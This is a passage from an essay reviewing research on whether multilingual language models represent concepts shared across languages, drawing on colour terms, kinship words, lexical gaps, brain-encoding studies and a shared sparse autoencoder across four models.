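| Translate into Italian, which separates *azzurro* from the darker *blu* | The distinction survives only if the context restores it | The distinction survives | The distinction survives in typical sentences and fails in unusual ones |
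| Add the difference between the Russian words while the model writes about a blue object in English | No consistent change in shade | The object becomes lighter or darker | Other details change, such as the kind of object |

These predictions assume that a pivot uses single English words. A model that converted *goluboy* to "light blue" would keep the distinction and produce results much like those of an interlingua. The more freely a pivot can combine English words, the harder it is to distinguish from a language-independent code by these tests.

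Existing evidence on the Russian blues comes mostly from what models write. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) gave GPT-4 the numerical codes of colours and asked for their names in Russian. The model's usual answer was *siniy* for 18 colour samples and *goluboy* for 33. Among 51 native Russian speakers, the figures were 29 and 26. GPT-4 therefore distinguished the two words but drew the boundary in a somewhat different place. The model could still pivot through English in its middle layers, because the colour code stays in the prompt and later layers can use it to work out the lightness.

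Models that process images seem to have fewer colour names in Russian than in English or Chinese. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that all the models tested had 21 English colour names in common and 22 Chinese ones, but only eight Russian ones. Individual models may have larger vocabularies. *Generating Bilingual Pragmatic Color References* (2018) found that a small model trained to describe colours in English and Chinese mostly kept each language's own contrasts instead of averaging them, though one language had some influence on the other.

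### Kinship, emotions and words with several meanings

If a model learns its shared features mostly from English, those features may capture only the distinctions that English makes. Words for relatives are one way to test this. Hindi has different words for a father's elder brother (*tau*) and younger brother (*chacha*), while English uses "uncle" for both.

In *Recognized but Not Produced*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) asked five open models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The English prompts stated the exact relationship. Two of the models also had to pick the right word from four options.

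| Model | Picked the right word | Wrote the right word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.7% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.9% | 24.2% |

GLM-5.1 did best of the five models, writing the right word 72.3% of the time. The picking task displayed the options and required only a letter as an answer, so the gap between picking and writing does not prove that the models had learned the words but failed to use them. Llama also wrote every Korean message in Latin letters, which counted as a failure.

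Some mistakes suggest that models may group relatives as English does. GPT-OSS used the Hindi word for a father's mother when the prompt specified a mother's mother, as if it had reduced the relationship to "grandmother" and then chosen the more familiar translation. Across five pairs of Hindi words, it was 90 percentage points more accurate for relatives on the father's side. The difference was 3.3 points for GLM-5.1, so models can keep the distinction. The mistakes could also occur because Hindi training text mentions the father's relatives more often. Telling these explanations apart would require examining the models' hidden states.

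In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) compared Korean and English emotion adjectives that have a one-word translation with 19 Korean and 27 English ones that do not. They put each word into the sentence "I am …" or its Korean equivalent, took the word's vector from inside a model trained on both languages, and measured how close it was to the nearest word in the other language.

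Words without a translation had weaker matches in 94% of the comparisons from Korean to English and 97% of those from English to Korean. The models therefore did not give an untranslatable Korean word the vector of the nearest English word, which would have made its match at least as close as those of other words. These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because the 4,000 comparisons in each direction reused the same words and ten sets of vectors. The vectors also came only from the first or last few layers. A model could keep an untranslatable word distinct in those layers and still treat it as its nearest English equivalent in the middle layers.

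Words with several meanings, like Weaver's "fast", offer another test. Russian *yazyk* means both the tongue in the mouth and a language, and English "tongue" can mean either, but Chinese has separate everyday words for them. A feature that responded to both Chinese words would be following a grouping from other languages. *The Typology of Polysemy* (Rabinovich and Xu, 2020) compares how languages combine meanings in single words, and *Crosslingual Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Languages Based on Multilingual Colexification Graphs* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) identifies such groupings for more than 2,000 concepts in 1,335 languages. Both papers describe languages rather than the internals of current models, and few researchers seem to have used these patterns to test features.

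English may also be harder to separate from the shared features than other languages are. *LangFIR* (2026) searched for language-specific features in Llama 3.1 8B and found fewer than five for most languages, with English consistently having the fewest. The researchers suggest that general concepts in the model are entangled with English. If they are right, disabling English-only features would be a weak test of an English pivot, because most English-specific information would be in features that look shared. A feature dictionary trained mostly on English could also explain the low count for English.

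Brinkmann and colleagues found a feature for grammatical gender, which is some evidence that the shared space isn't limited to distinctions English makes. Russian's separate words for light and dark blue and Hindi's separate words for different kinds of uncles are harder cases because fewer languages make those distinctions.

### Features without a name

Researchers label features in words, so they are most likely to notice the ones that correspond to human concepts. Some, including Brinkmann and colleagues, also choose features because they are easy to interpret. A model could have many shared features that no one has named, and the published examples would still all look like familiar concepts.

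*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives some idea of how much a search for words can miss. The researchers derived a vector for each concept by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to talk about it, recording the model's state just before it answered, and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the vector with 16 J-lens directions, each of which belongs to one token. The approximation accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

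The small, word-indexed part had most of the effect on the model's answers, though. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. In another, it answered questions that required an intermediate step it didn't write out. In both, the researchers swapped one concept for another by changing either the word-indexed part or the remainder. In the naming test, they scaled both changes to the same size.

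| Test | Success with the word-indexed part | Success with the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an item: the new one enters the model's top five answers | 59% | 5% |
| Question with an intermediate step: the answer changes to fit the new concept | 61% | 28% |

Much of the remainder's effect was indirect. Its success rate on questions with an intermediate step fell from 28% to 6% when the researchers held the related word directions at their normal values. The vectors for these questions came from a different procedure and used 25 directions, which explained 10–15% of their variance.

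These results partly answer the objection. Changing the concepts that researchers can name changes the model's answer, so those concepts are more than convenient labels for something unimportant. But the outcome of both tests is a word, which favours directions that the researchers defined by their effect on words. Other tasks may depend on other parts of the state, as continuing a Spanish passage seemed to.

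The 93% need not consist of alien concepts either. Most features with little connection to the J-lens directions concerned low-level syntax and bookkeeping. Some of the remainder may represent ordinary concepts that have no single token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears in the readings as two separate words, and an English reading of *goluboy* would also need more than one word. But the researchers could not make sense of some readings, and they do not know whether these were noise, concepts without a one-word name or something they failed to recognise.

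The words in a readable list may not each correspond to a separate concept. The researchers estimated that about 25 J-lens directions are active at once. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest that this overstates the number of ideas, because several words can describe aspects of the same thing. For instance, when Claude read a list of animals, the readings soon included most of the animals on the list, even those it had not reached yet. The model seems to have represented the category, and the lens returned words that belong to it. Later analyses put the number of separate ideas at one or two per layer.

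The strong sense of "human concept" also requires that concepts combine. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an inner language, the language of thought, whose symbols have a grammar. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" use the same concepts in different roles. The J-lens might return "dog", "cat" and "chase" for both sentences without showing who chased whom. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note that only a few J-lens directions are strongly active at a time, as they would expect from a system that imitates discrete symbols. They think the parallel with a human language of thought deserves further study. However, the same pattern would appear if the model held an unordered collection of words. To show that the model's shared features form a language in Fodor's sense, researchers would have to find how the model assigns them to roles and whether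 it does so the same way in every language.

### Brain scans from speakers of 21 languages

Another way to test whether shared features are human concepts is to compare them with people's brain activity. An MIT study published in *Nature Neuroscience* on 23 November 2026 did this with speakers of 21 languages, according to *Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026). *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda et al., 2025), an earlier conference paper on the work, describes two experiments.

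The first used brain scans of people listening to a short passage in their native language, one of 12. The researchers averaged the activity of the language network, a set of regions in the left hemisphere, into a single signal over time. They also ran the passages through 20 multilingual language models and recorded the internal vectors. They then fitted an encoding model, a weighted sum that predicts the brain signal from those vectors:

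predicted activity = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is a number from the language model's vector for the words a person is hearing, and each *w* is a weight learned from the scans. The predictions were better than chance in each language. Weights learned from 11 of the languages also gave better-than-chance predictions for the twelfth, even across language families.

The second experiment applied the same method to new scans from speakers of nine more languages. Encoding models trained only on data from people listening to or reading English also predicted brain activity in the new languages. Word length and word frequency did not explain the results, and the researchers found no evidence that similar grammar or sounds did. They conclude that the shared part of the brain response most likely reflects meaning.

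The transfer supports the premise that human languages share content that models also represent. But successful prediction does not show that a model's concepts match human ones. Suppose a language model's vector has two components, one for dogs and one for cathedrals, and the averaged brain signal is their sum. The states (2, 0) and (0, 2) then both predict a signal of 2. The encoding model would be perfectly accurate in every language, but no one could tell from its predictions whether a state represented dogs or cathedrals. Real encoding models use many more numbers, but they still reduce them to one signal, which could largely follow something general, such as how much new information a sentence contains.

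The transfer was strongest with the language models that represented translations most similarly. We would expect this if meaning drives the result, but the method also makes it likely, because weights from one language can work for another only if the model's vectors have much the same layout in both.

*Open reviews* (2025), a review of the study's preprint, raises other concerns. The researchers located each person's language network with a test in English, which all the participants knew. This may have favoured parts of the network that respond to several languages. They also excluded participants whose brain activity did not correlate with that of other people listening to the same passage, and the reviewer worried that this left out a large share of the original data. The reviewer still found the results compelling overall.

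More detailed data support the same conclusion. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) used scans of English, Chinese and French speakers who had heard the same story. They fitted a separate encoding model for each small volume of the brain, and these encoding models transferred between languages in regions involved in language and in following a narrative. Language models trained on entirely different languages also had similar internal geometry, especially in the middle layers.

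Human brains may share concepts between languages only as patterns across many neurons. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* describes recordings from bilingual people in which single neurons responded differently to the same phrase in two languages. Across the whole population of neurons, the relations among concepts were the same in both languages, and the researchers found a similar geometry in mBERT. If this is how brains represent meaning, a model does not need one neuron per concept to resemble them. But similar relations do not show that the model and the brain compute with the same features, because rotating a set of vectors changes each vector but not the relations among them.

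### One feature dictionary for several models

Features shared across languages could also be peculiar to one model. If models with different designs and training data develop the same features, those features are unlikely to be a quirk of one training run.

Separately trained dictionaries are hard to compare because they can differ even when trained on the same data. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) instead trained one sparse autoencoder on four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its states into activations of the shared features, and its own decoder, which turns those activations back into states. The models read the same passages, and the training rewarded features that could reconstruct one model's states from another's.

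The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. Its features were also more consistent across models, with activations that correlated 1.8 times as strongly as those of the best-matched features from separate dictionaries. Descriptions written for the shared features remained useful across the models. The researchers could also add a new model by training only an encoder and a decoder for it.

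Some of this agreement comes from the method, which pushed the models towards the same features during training. But when each model selected its features independently, most features were still used about equally by all four. If the models had very little in common, a single dictionary should also have reconstructed their states much less well. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for the models they tested.

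The result makes it less likely that the features are a code peculiar to one model, at least for most of what the dictionary captures. They could still be a code peculiar to language models in general. All four models were trained to predict text written by people, and they could have learned the same useful groupings even where no speaker would recognise them. The colour study found something like this, with more agreement between languages than between the models and human vision. Training a dictionary on several models and many languages, then testing it on examples such as pale blue suits and mothers' mothers, could help show which features common to models also match distinctions that people make.
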